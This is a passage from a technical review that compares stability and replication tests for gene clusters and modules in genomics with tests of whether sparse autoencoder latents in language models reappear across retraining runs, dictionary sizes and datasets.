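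Researchers must judge how much to alter the data. A large change may destroy the structure, while a very small one makes every run return the same groups. *Performance Evaluation and Enhancement of Biclustering Algorithms* (Dale, Nishimoto and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2018) lists the program OPSM as deterministic, so repeated runs on unchanged data would return identical groups and reveal nothing about their stability.

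Each resampled copy commonly keeps a random 80 per cent of the samples. Any two copies then share about 80 per cent of their samples, so their agreement overstates how reliably the same groups would appear in entirely new samples. In a dataset with only 7 conditions, each copy loses just one or two.

The usual measure of agreement between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to either:

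J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For a bicluster, the sets can be its genes, its conditions or its matrix entries, and the choice matters. Suppose a bicluster has 20 genes and 10 conditions, and its best match in a rerun has the same dimensions but shares only 18 genes and 4 conditions:

| | Original | Rerun | Shared | In either | Jaccard |
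|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 20 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Conditions | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Matrix entries | 200 | 200 | 72 | 328 | 0.22 |

The gene set is stable, but the conditions under which these genes appear to act together are not. Dale and colleagues compare biclusters by their genes alone, which would give this pair a score of 0.82.

The comparison should also leave out any conditions that the altered copy lacks. Otherwise, if the copy is missing 2 of the 10 conditions, a rerun that recovers every remaining entry still shares only 160 of the original 200 and scores 0.8.

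Lee, Lee and Jun (2011), in *Stability-based validation of bicluster solutions*, proposed a stability index for biclusters. A simple index of this kind takes each original bicluster, finds its best match in every rerun, and averages the scores:

Sᵢ = (1/R) Σᵣ maxⱼ J(Bᵢ, Cᵣⱼ)

Here Bᵢ is bicluster i from the full dataset, Cᵣⱼ is bicluster j from rerun r, and R is the number of reruns. Averaging Sᵢ over all the original biclusters gives a score for the whole list.

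An average match score can hide large differences between runs. Best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6, and so do three matches of 0.6, but in the first case two runs recovered the group nearly intact and the third mostly lost it. Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon's *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data* (2002) therefore examines the whole distribution of similarities between runs.

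Chance agreement also depends on group size. Two random groups that each contain half of all genes have a Jaccard index of about 0.33, while two random groups of 50 genes out of 6,000 have one of about 0.004. Taking the best match raises the score further when a rerun returns many biclusters, because one of them will resemble almost any group. Matching in both directions helps to expose this. If ten original biclusters all recur in a rerun that returns 100, the originals score 1, but the other 90 new biclusters may have no counterpart among them.

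### Consensus clustering

Cancer researchers often cluster patients' samples to look for subtypes of a disease. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, avoid the matching problem by following pairs of samples through the reruns. They draw a random 80 per cent of the samples, cluster them, and repeat this 500 times, or 200 times with a slower algorithm. For every pair of samples i and j, they then calculate

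M(i, j) = (runs that put i and j in the same cluster) / (runs that include both)

Any two samples will both be present in about 320 of 500 runs. If they share a cluster in 304 of those, their consensus value is 0.95. When the clusters are perfectly stable, every consensus value is 0 or 1. A heat map of the consensus matrix, with samples ordered by cluster, then shows solid blocks on an empty background. The average consensus value over all pairs of samples in a cluster measures that cluster's stability.

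Most clustering algorithms require the researcher to choose the number of clusters, K. Monti and colleagues repeat the procedure for each K and plot the cumulative distribution of the consensus values, which is the share of pairs at or below each value from 0 to 1. They recommend choosing the largest K that still produces a clear increase in the area under this curve, and also inspecting the heat maps.

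The area under the cumulative curve from 0 to 1 is a weak guide because it equals one minus the average value. If an algorithm always makes K clusters of equal size, a random pair shares a cluster about 1/K of the time, whether or not the clusters are stable. The areas for two, three, four and five clusters are then about 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. The area grows by 33 per cent at three clusters but only 12.5 per cent at four and 7 per cent at five, so the rule tends to favour three or four clusters whatever the data contain. In simulations with four, five or six real clusters, a version of the rule repeatedly chose three clusters. The share of pairs with intermediate values, say between 0.1 and 0.9, did much better because it is low only when most pairs are consistently together or consistently apart.

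Monti and colleagues tested their method on two simulated 60-sample datasets without clusters, and it correctly reported a single cluster in both. Among 248 childhood leukaemia samples with six known subtypes, the area suggested five clusters, but the heat maps showed the six subtypes and one sample in a cluster by itself. The method did worse on 99 samples from 13 normal tissues, where it supported no more than seven clusters. Monti and colleagues had also first restricted each real dataset to genes that distinguish its known classes, which made the clusters easier to find than they would be for someone looking for unknown subtypes.

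### Factorisations from many random starts

Like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), many methods that factorise the expression matrix start from random numbers, so different runs can give different components on the same data. Researchers can treat this as another kind of instability and pool the components from many runs.

ICASSO does this for independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. It runs ICA many times from random starts, on resampled data, or both. It then calculates the absolute correlation between every pair of components and groups the similar ones. It uses absolute values because ICA cannot determine a component's sign, so one run may return the negative of another run's component. ICASSO represents each group by its most central member. Each group's score is the average similarity among its members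 minus their average similarity to components outside the group. A score near 1 indicates a component that nearly every run finds in almost the same form.

In *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019) developed a similar procedure for non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates the expression matrix as the product of two matrices with no negative entries. One gives each gene's weight in each "program", a set of genes that cells use together, and the other gives how much each cell uses each program. An SAE's activations are also non-negative, though its directions can have negative entries.

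When Kotliar and colleagues ran NMF repeatedly on the same simulated data, some runs split a true program into several components and others merged several programs into one. Their remedy, consensus NMF, has six steps:

1. Run NMF many times on the same data, with the same number of programs but different seeds. Rescale each program to length 1.
2. Pool the programs from all runs. With 200 runs and 14 programs per run, the pool contains 2,800.
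3. Calculate each program's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the pool. The number of neighbours is 30 per cent of the number of runs, or 60 in this example. Drop the program if the average distance is above a cut-off.
4. Divide the remaining programs into 14 clusters.
5. Take the median weight of each gene within each cluster. These medians form the consensus programs.
6. Keep the consensus programs fixed and recalculate how much each cell uses them. Then keep the usage fixed and refit the programs to all genes, including those left out earlier to save time.

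Step 3 removes most programs that appear in fewer than about 30 per cent of runs. These programs are often splits or mergers, and taking medians in step 5 limits the influence of any that remain. Kotliar and colleagues chose the cut-off for each dataset by inspecting the distances, with values ranging from 0.03 to 0.10. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the squared distance is 2(1 − c), so a distance of 0.10 corresponds to a similarity of 0.995. This is much stricter than the 0.8 mentioned earlier for matching latents to planted features, although programs without negative weights tend to be more alike to begin with.

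Consensus NMF did well on 15,000 simulated cells of 13 types, in which some cells of four types also used an activity program. When 5 per cent of the genes assigned to the activity program were false positives, consensus NMF found 61 per cent of the program's true genes, compared with 57 per cent for consensus ICA and 56 per cent for grouping the cells by their true types and activity. But when the cell types had realistic, uneven frequencies, consensus NMF missed the programs of some rare types, so a program's absence from the consensus is weak evidence that it does not exist.

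Stability was also an unreliable guide to the number of programs. Kotliar and colleagues warn against automatically choosing the most stable number, which would have given the wrong answer on their simulated data. On real data, they found much the same core programs when they changed the number by up to four in either direction, which is more reassuring than a high stability score for a single number.

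The filter in step 3 makes the final agreement look better than it was, because it keeps only programs that are close to many others. A report of the programs' stability should include how many the filter removed.

A more basic limitation is that every run uses the same cells. Agreement between seeds shows that the search reliably reaches the same answer on those cells, but not that it would do so on new ones. *ORAI1 mutation with mixed loss- and gain-of-function properties causes immunodeficiency and HLH* (2025) applied consensus NMF to immune cells from a patient and healthy controls. It tried every number of programs from 5 to 30, with 200 runs each, and chose 17 as the smallest stable solution. Three of the 17 programs were specific to individual samples, and another five had low usage. Every run includes each sample's peculiarities, so changing the seed will not remove them. Leaving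 out whole samples or patients would be a better test.

### Stable clusters in data without clusters

Consensus clustering can also produce clean blocks from data without clusters. Monti and colleagues' tests on such data avoided this problem partly because they used hierarchical clustering, which put most samples in one large cluster and a few stragglers in clusters of their own. That result is easy to recognise as a failure to find groups. k-means tends to divide samples more evenly. In simulations with samples spread evenly over a square, k-means with four clusters cut the square in almost the same places in every subsample because the corners fixed the clusters' positions, so the heat map showed four crisp blocks.

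*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) explains why k-means can be stable on data with no clusters. k-means looks for the k centres that minimise the average squared distance between each point and its nearest centre. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and k is 2. The best centres are 0.25 and 0.75, which puts the boundary at 0.5. The data have no gap there, but no other boundary is as good, so with enough data every new sample will give almost the same one. The same is true for any other k, with the line cut into k equal pieces.

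Rerunning k-means from random starts does not reveal the problem in this example. k-means alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. If the boundary is at b, the averages on the two sides are b/2 and (1 + b)/2, and the new boundary lies halfway between them, at b/2 + 1/4. Repeating this step moves any starting boundary towards 0.5. For example, a boundary that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on.

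The general theorem applies to algorithms that optimize an objective, such as the average squared distance. If only one grouping is best for the full population, the algorithm becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not that grouping corresponds to real clusters. Ben-David, Pál and Simon, in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* (2007), completed the argument for k-means by showing that its stability depends only on the number of optimal solutions.

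In another of Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál's examples, the data form two real clusters, with half the points spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. If a researcher asks for three clusters, k-means has to split one of the intervals. Splitting either one gives the same average squared distance, 0.833, so different samples give different answers. This instability should warn the researcher that three is the wrong number.

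But if the left interval contains 49 per cent of the data and the right one 51 per cent, splitting the right interval gives an average of 0.823 and splitting the left one gives 0.843, so there is a single best answer. In a sample of 100 points, the left interval gets at least half of the points nearly half the time, so the runs often disagree about which interval to split. In a sample of 100,000, the left interval almost never gets half, so the runs nearly always agree. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, so more data can make the wrong number of clusters look stable.

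Von Luxburg later argued that this conclusion is too pessimistic for k-means in practice. The theorem assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution, but real k-means can get stuck in a worse one. She distinguishes "jittering", in which a boundary shifts slightly between samples, from "jumping", in which the algorithm reaches a substantially different solution. With two well-separated clusters and three centres, k-means may split the left cluster from one random start and the right cluster from another, even if one split is slightly better. This jumping is a useful sign that there are too many centres.

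The sign is less reliable when k-means has too few centres, because the result may then be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. Von Luxburg also limits her conclusions to compact, well-separated clusters, and to numbers of clusters nearer 10 than 100. Her conclusions offer little guidance for methods that return thousands of overlapping groups.

Instability is generally more informative than stability. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that a clustering can be very unstable only if many data points lie near its boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries cut through a dense region. But they also constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries cut through dense regions, so stability does not rule this out.

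### Comparing stability with a null

A stability score therefore needs a baseline from data without clusters. Von Luxburg describes one way to make the comparison:

normalised instability = instability in the real data / instability in the null data

If two runs disagree on 2 per cent of the points in both the real data and the null data, the ratio is 1 and the low disagreement is no evidence of clusters. Comparing with null data is also necessary for choosing the number of clusters, because instability tends to rise with that number even in data without clusters. Von Luxburg notes that normalisation often made no difference in her experience, but that nobody had compared the different methods thoroughly.

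The choice of null matters here too, because shuffling the data removes the correlations between genes. If many genes rise and fall together, the patients form a long, narrow cloud, which k-means will cut across in the same places each time. Shuffled data form a rounder cloud that is harder to divide consistently, so the real data may look more stable than the null even if they have no clusters.

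A stricter null keeps the correlations between genes but removes any clusters of patients. To build it, the researcher calculates the principal components of the real data, replaces the patients' scores on each component with random draws from a bell curve of the same width, and converts the result back to expression values. In a simulation based on 202 brain tumours, consensus clustering produced heat maps with two, three or four blocks. The four blocks were as crisp as the four in the real data, which researchers had interpreted as subtypes of the disease. The subtypes may still be real, but the heat map is not good evidence for them.

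This null would be unsuitable for testing gene groups, because it would preserve the correlations between genes that the search is meant to find, including the co-expression modules. Shuffled data are a better baseline, but a group that reflects a confounder, such as growth rate, will usually be more stable than groups found in shuffled data, because the confounder is present in nearly every subsample. If the researcher has measured the confounder, a more useful test is to remove its effect first, as Venet and colleagues did with proliferation, and see whether the group still recurs.

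## Retraining sparse autoencoders to test stability

Researchers test the stability of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by retraining it with new seeds and counting how many of its latents reappear.

### Matching latents between runs

The researcher trains several SAEs on the same network layer, changing only the random seed. A latent's number in one SAE doesn't identify its counterpart in another, so for each pair of SAEs, the researcher calculates the cosine similarity between every output direction in one and every output direction in the other.

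There are two common ways to pair the latents. Best-match pairing gives each latent its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has the same counterpart. One-to-one pairing uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of exclusive pairs with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one SAE have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latent B1 in the other, and of 0.1 and 0.2 to B2. Best-match pairing assigns both to B1. One-to-one pairing assigns A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, a poor match, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 0.8 + 0.1. On real SAEs the choice rarely matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

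A pair usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The reappearance probability of latent i is then

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is the number of other SAEs and Xᵢ is the number of them that contain a match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, so each latent had 95 chances to reappear. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. Most researchers train far fewer. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly used three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test 49 per cent of the time.

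### Matches expected by chance

The simplest null model replaces the second SAE with random directions. GPT-2's layers have 768 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size. For the best of n random directions in d dimensions, a standard approximation gives

√(2 ln n / d) = √(2 × 9.70 / 768) ≈ 0.16

when n is 16,384. This is slightly too high, and the average best match is nearer 0.14. Either way, a match of 0.7 is practically impossible by chance under this null.

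But the random-direction null assumes that latents could point anywhere, whereas an SAE has to place them where the activations vary. If all the directions lay in the same 20 dimensions, about 97 per cent of random directions would have a match of at least 0.7 among 16,384 others. Real dictionaries (sets of SAE directions) span many more dimensions than that. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of sets of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill, and found about 620 for stable latents and 450 to 500 for unstable ones. A family of related latents may still lie in far fewer dimensions, and there the null would be much too easy to beat.

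Lim and colleagues used a null that preserves crowding. They randomly rotated the whole second dictionary, which leaves the angles between its latents unchanged. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. But the rotation also turns the dictionary away from the directions in which the activations vary, so this null is still too easy to beat. Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, which Korznikov and colleagues used for their frozen decoders, would make a stricter null.

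Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable across a wide range of thresholds. Descriptions of these latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks, so retraining detects a failure that automated interpretation misses. But retraining cannot show that the stable latents of a trained network are features the network uses, because every run uses the same text, and a regularity in that text could produce the same latent each time.

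### Why estimates of seed dependence differ

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, on GPT-2, the mean reappearance probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen latent has a match in another run, was about 0.75. This is the same kind of quantity as Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent.

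One reason for the gap is that the studies used different matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only output directions. Paulo and Belrose matched latents separately by output direction and by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both kinds of rule to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48 per cent of latents had a similar output direction in another run, but only 1.7 per cent met the stricter rule.

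Gerasimov and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, with only 16,384 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, but the effect varies. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary lowered the stable share only from 45 to 43 per cent in the middle of GPT-2, but raised the unstable share from 6 to 47 per cent in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, another small language model.

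The larger language model is less clearly the cause. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which is much larger than GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of latents were unstable, compared with 8 per cent in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found that 42 per cent of 32,768 latents were shared in a small model, Pythia-160M. For a close variant of that model and the same dictionary size, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 57 per cent of latents as stable, which requires a match in nearly every run rather than just one. The matching rule may not explain the whole difference, because the SAEs came from different parts of the network, but the gap is large even though the model and dictionary size are nearly the same.

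Stability also depends on how many latents are active per token. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and found that 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128 and only 3 per cent with 256. With 256 active, most latents never fired, but only about 16 per cent of those that did were stable.

Each of the three studies trained all its SAEs on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes latents easier to match, so even the lower estimates may overstate how well latents would match if the SAEs were trained on different text.

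Averages also don't show how much reproducibility varies between latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1 per cent would be absent from all eight, so many latents must be much more reproducible than the average and many others much less.

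### What unstable latents represent

Unstable latents could be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much they matter by removing random samples of stable and unstable latents and measuring the effect on the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm on both measures, so stable latents account for most of the reconstruction.

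Stable and unstable latents also tend to have different descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens. This suggests that unfinished training is not the only cause of instability.

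A different explanation is that several sets of latents can describe the same part of the activations equally well. For example, suppose that some activations spread evenly over four dimensions. One SAE might learn the four axes as its directions, and another might learn

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Both sets span the same space, but every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent in one has a match in the other. SAE activations cannot be negative, so each SAE would also need the opposite directions, but those do not match either. Comparing the subspaces would therefore show perfect agreement, even though matching individual latents would show none.

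Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. The subspace is large, which weakens this evidence. A random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 59 per cent of the squared length of any other set of directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked almost as well in another, which suggests that instability is concentrated in particular regions.

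Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, although different runs found similar low-dimensional regions for them. The experiment shows that crowding real features into a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a language model.

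Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own SAE were more likely to reappear, although they had expected isolated latents to be the most stable. Such a latent could pass the test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared when matched latents fire. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches. The stable latents in crowded regions therefore seem to be genuine repeats. The subspace explanation could still hold for the unstable ones.

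*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation for concepts that vary continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for ages and temperatures lie on smooth curves. An SAE can cover such a curve with latents that each respond to one stretch of it, but nothing determines where the stretches begin. When k-means divides an evenly filled line, the ends of the line fix the cuts. A loop has no ends, so any rotation of the cuts is equally good, and different seeds may produce different cuts.

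Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that the unit of interpretation should often be a group of latents rather than a single one. They look for these groups by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. Working with groups would make interpretability more like the study of gene modules, but the groups would need their own stability test.

### Changing the data or the dictionary size

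Changing only the random seed between SAE training runs corresponds to the random restarts in consensus matrix factorisation. Resampling in genomics leaves out some samples in each run, so the equivalent for SAEs is to train each one on different text.

Few researchers have retrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to test their stability. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image network, with four different seeds, and the average similarity of matched latents was about 0.5. They reported a similar trend when they altered 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

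In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match latents between SAEs trained on fewer activations and one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents matched after 5 million activations, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality much earlier, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have stabilised.

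The SAEs in this experiment saw different amounts of data, so comparing them is not equivalent to resampling. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. If the runs did share starting weights, changing the seed as well would probably lower the overlap further.

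In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) consider it impractical to draw resampled copies of training sets with millions or billions of activations, because of the memory and storage required. Training each SAE on a different set of documents would avoid most of that memory and storage use. It would also be better than leaving out random tokens, because tokens from the same document are related, much like samples from the same patient. Agreement across different models would still have to be tested separately.

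Changing the dictionary size corresponds to changing the number of clusters, which a biologist would expect to produce different groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether SAEs discover canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. It compares SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

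Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE cut its squared error by almost 10 per cent, so they contained information that the smallest SAE had missed.

Larger SAEs have the opposite problem, because merging features can lower the sparsity penalty. A small SAE might represent a blue square with one latent for "blue" and another for "square", while a larger one can learn a single latent for "blue square", so that only one latent has to fire. To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the output directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition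 was far from exact.

Leask and colleagues nevertheless found that these SAEs were very reproducible at a fixed size, with 94 per cent of latents having a match above 0.7. An SAE can therefore be stable across runs without its latents being canonical units, just as k-means can return the same wrong number of clusters every time.

| What changes between runs | Genomic counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
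| Seed | Restarting a factorisation on the same data | Gerasimov and colleagues: mean reappearance of about 0.75 |
| Training data | Resampling the samples | Fel and colleagues: instability after altering 5 or 10 per cent of the data |
| Dictionary size | Changing the number of clusters | Leask and colleagues: 657 of 1,536 latents had no match in an SAE half the size |

### The dispute over consistency

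Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between runs should be an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If the latents change, researchers have to describe them all again and cannot easily replicate circuits built from the old ones. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it through particular latents also assume those latents are well defined.

They also argue that high consistency is achievable. After one-to-one matching, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80. The latents that fired most often averaged 0.96 and the rarest averaged 0.51. A language model also compared the descriptions of matched latents on a scale of 1 to 10. The most similar group, which contained 83 per cent of the pairs, averaged 8.3, and the least similar group averaged 1.7.

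Their theoretical case rests on a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that two dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents per input, and that neither can produce the same vector from two different sets of k activations. Given a suitable set of inputs, the dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. The theorem guarantees this with

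k × C(n, k)²

inputs, where n is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, this is about 10³⁶³. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not promise it, and real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly.

Paulo and Belrose prefer to see an SAE as a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. They found that latents missing from other runs had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to fragments of words, so discarding every unmatched latent would have removed an interpretable one. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but want evidence of consistency before anyone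 relies on that run for claims about causes or safety.

Song and colleagues' own artificial data show that SAEs can recover features well despite low consistency between runs. When they gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 planted features, the average similarity was 0.95 between latents and planted features, but only 0.77 between latents from different runs. The spare latents could differ between runs without harming recovery.

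High consistency can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed, so latents from different layers may match partly for that reason. In the extreme case, SAEs whose directions stayed frozen at the same random values would agree perfectly without having learned any directions.

The choice of measure can change which SAE design appears more consistent. Song and colleagues rate TopK SAEs as more consistent than ordinary ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, find the opposite. Song and colleagues average over all latents, including rarely active ones, which were more common in their ReLU SAEs. They also tuned each design for consistency.

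Whether a latent must reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed should depend on the claim being made. If the latent serves as a spam filter, only its accuracy on new messages matters. But a claim that the network represents a concept as a separate unit implies that the unit is not just one of several equally good ways to divide the activations. Failure to reappear is a serious objection to that claim, although the subspace may still be real.

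### Methods for more stable dictionaries

One remedy is to pool latents from several runs, much as consensus matrix factorisation pools gene programs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored higher than the ordinary SAE on interpretability (0.850 vs 0.818) and probing (0.673 vs 0.656), but slightly worse on two tests that remove latents. The selection guarantees high stability at the start, so stability after the further training is a fairer test. By then some latents had become less reproducible, apparently because less stable directions were useful for reconstruction.

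Gadgil and colleagues keep all the latents instead. Their "naive bagging" averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds, which amounts to joining their dictionaries. Their "boosting" trains each new SAE on the errors left by the previous ones. They report that ensembling improved reconstruction and stability compared with a single SAE with the same total number of latents. An ensemble is less likely to miss a latent that appears in only some runs, but it doesn't show which latents are dependable. Naive bagging also accumulates duplicate latents.

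In Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, every direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures. On image networks, archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older factorisation methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get the method to reconstruct activations competitively on text.

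Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty left about 90 per cent of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still live in the version they examined most closely. The number of passing latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

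They also report that steering the model with a latent succeeded 13.0 per cent of the time with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. These rates include only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0 per cent, and most of the improvement disappears.

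## Replicating groups in new datasets and new models

Resampling and retraining both reuse the data that produced the groups, so a group can pass both tests and still be specific to one set of patients or one trained network. Replication is a harder test because it checks the groups in new data or a new model that was not used to find them.

### Why rediscovery is a poor test

The obvious way to replicate a gene module is to run the same search on new data and see whether the module comes back. Researchers count the genes each old module shares with each new one and test every overlap with Fisher's exact test. Langfelder and colleagues did this with gene expression in human and chimpanzee brains. A human module of 360 genes, which they label blue, broke up in the chimpanzee data, where 155 of its genes joined no module, 85 fell into one module, 52 into another and 27 into a third.

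The blue genes may really act together less in chimpanzees, or the program may simply have drawn its boundaries in different places. Langfelder and colleagues call it weak non-preservation when a search misses the module at its current settings, and strong non-preservation when no settings would find it. Rerunning the search can establish only weak non-preservation, which is not enough to show that two species differ. The overlap test was also too easy to pass, since every human module, including the blue one, shared significantly more genes with some chimpanzee module than expected by chance.

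Confusing the two kinds can produce false discoveries. In a comparison of men's and women's brains, three modules from the male data had no counterpart in the female data, which looked like a sex difference. But when Langfelder and colleagues measured the same genes directly in the female data, all three showed moderate to strong evidence of preservation. Similarly, when a latent fails to reappear in a retrained sparse autoencoder (SAE), the structure it captured may still be present.

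### Carrying the module to new data

The alternative is to keep the gene list fixed and measure whether those genes still behave like a module in the new data. This avoids a second search, whose settings could affect the result. It also works for groups that no search produced, such as a Gene Ontology category.

Langfelder and colleagues measure two properties. Density is how strongly the members vary together in the new data. Connectivity, in their sense, is whether the pattern of strong and weak relationships inside the module stays the same. A module can keep one and lose the other, as this example with three genes shows:

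| | Correlation A–B | Correlation A–C | Correlation B–C | Average | Match with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |
| New dataset 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| New dataset 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1 |

The last column is the correlation between the new row and the original one. In dataset 1 the genes are farther apart than before but keep their pattern, while in dataset 2 they are as close as before but their pattern is reversed.

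The four density statistics are the average correlation between members, their average connection strength (a correlation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), the share of the members' variance that the module's eigengene explains, and the members' average correlation with the eigengene. Where a statistic uses signed correlations, a correlation that has changed sign lowers the module's score. The three connectivity statistics measure whether the correlations between pairs keep their pattern, whether the same genes still have the strongest connections inside the module, and whether the same genes are still closest to the eigengene.

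To get a baseline, the researcher shuffles the module labels among the genes in the new data, recalculates every statistic, and repeats this many times. Each statistic then becomes a Z score:

Z = (observed value − average of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values

The scores combine as follows:

Zdensity = median of the four density Z scores

Zconnectivity = median of the three connectivity Z scores

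Zsummary = (Zdensity + Zconnectivity) / 2

For example, density scores of 14, 12, 9 and 4 have a median of 10.5, and connectivity scores of 6, 5 and 2 have a median of 5, so Zsummary is 7.75. Langfelder and colleagues treat a Zsummary above 10 as strong evidence of preservation, 2 to 10 as weak to moderate evidence, and below 2 as none. They chose these thresholds from simulations and regard them as rough guidelines.

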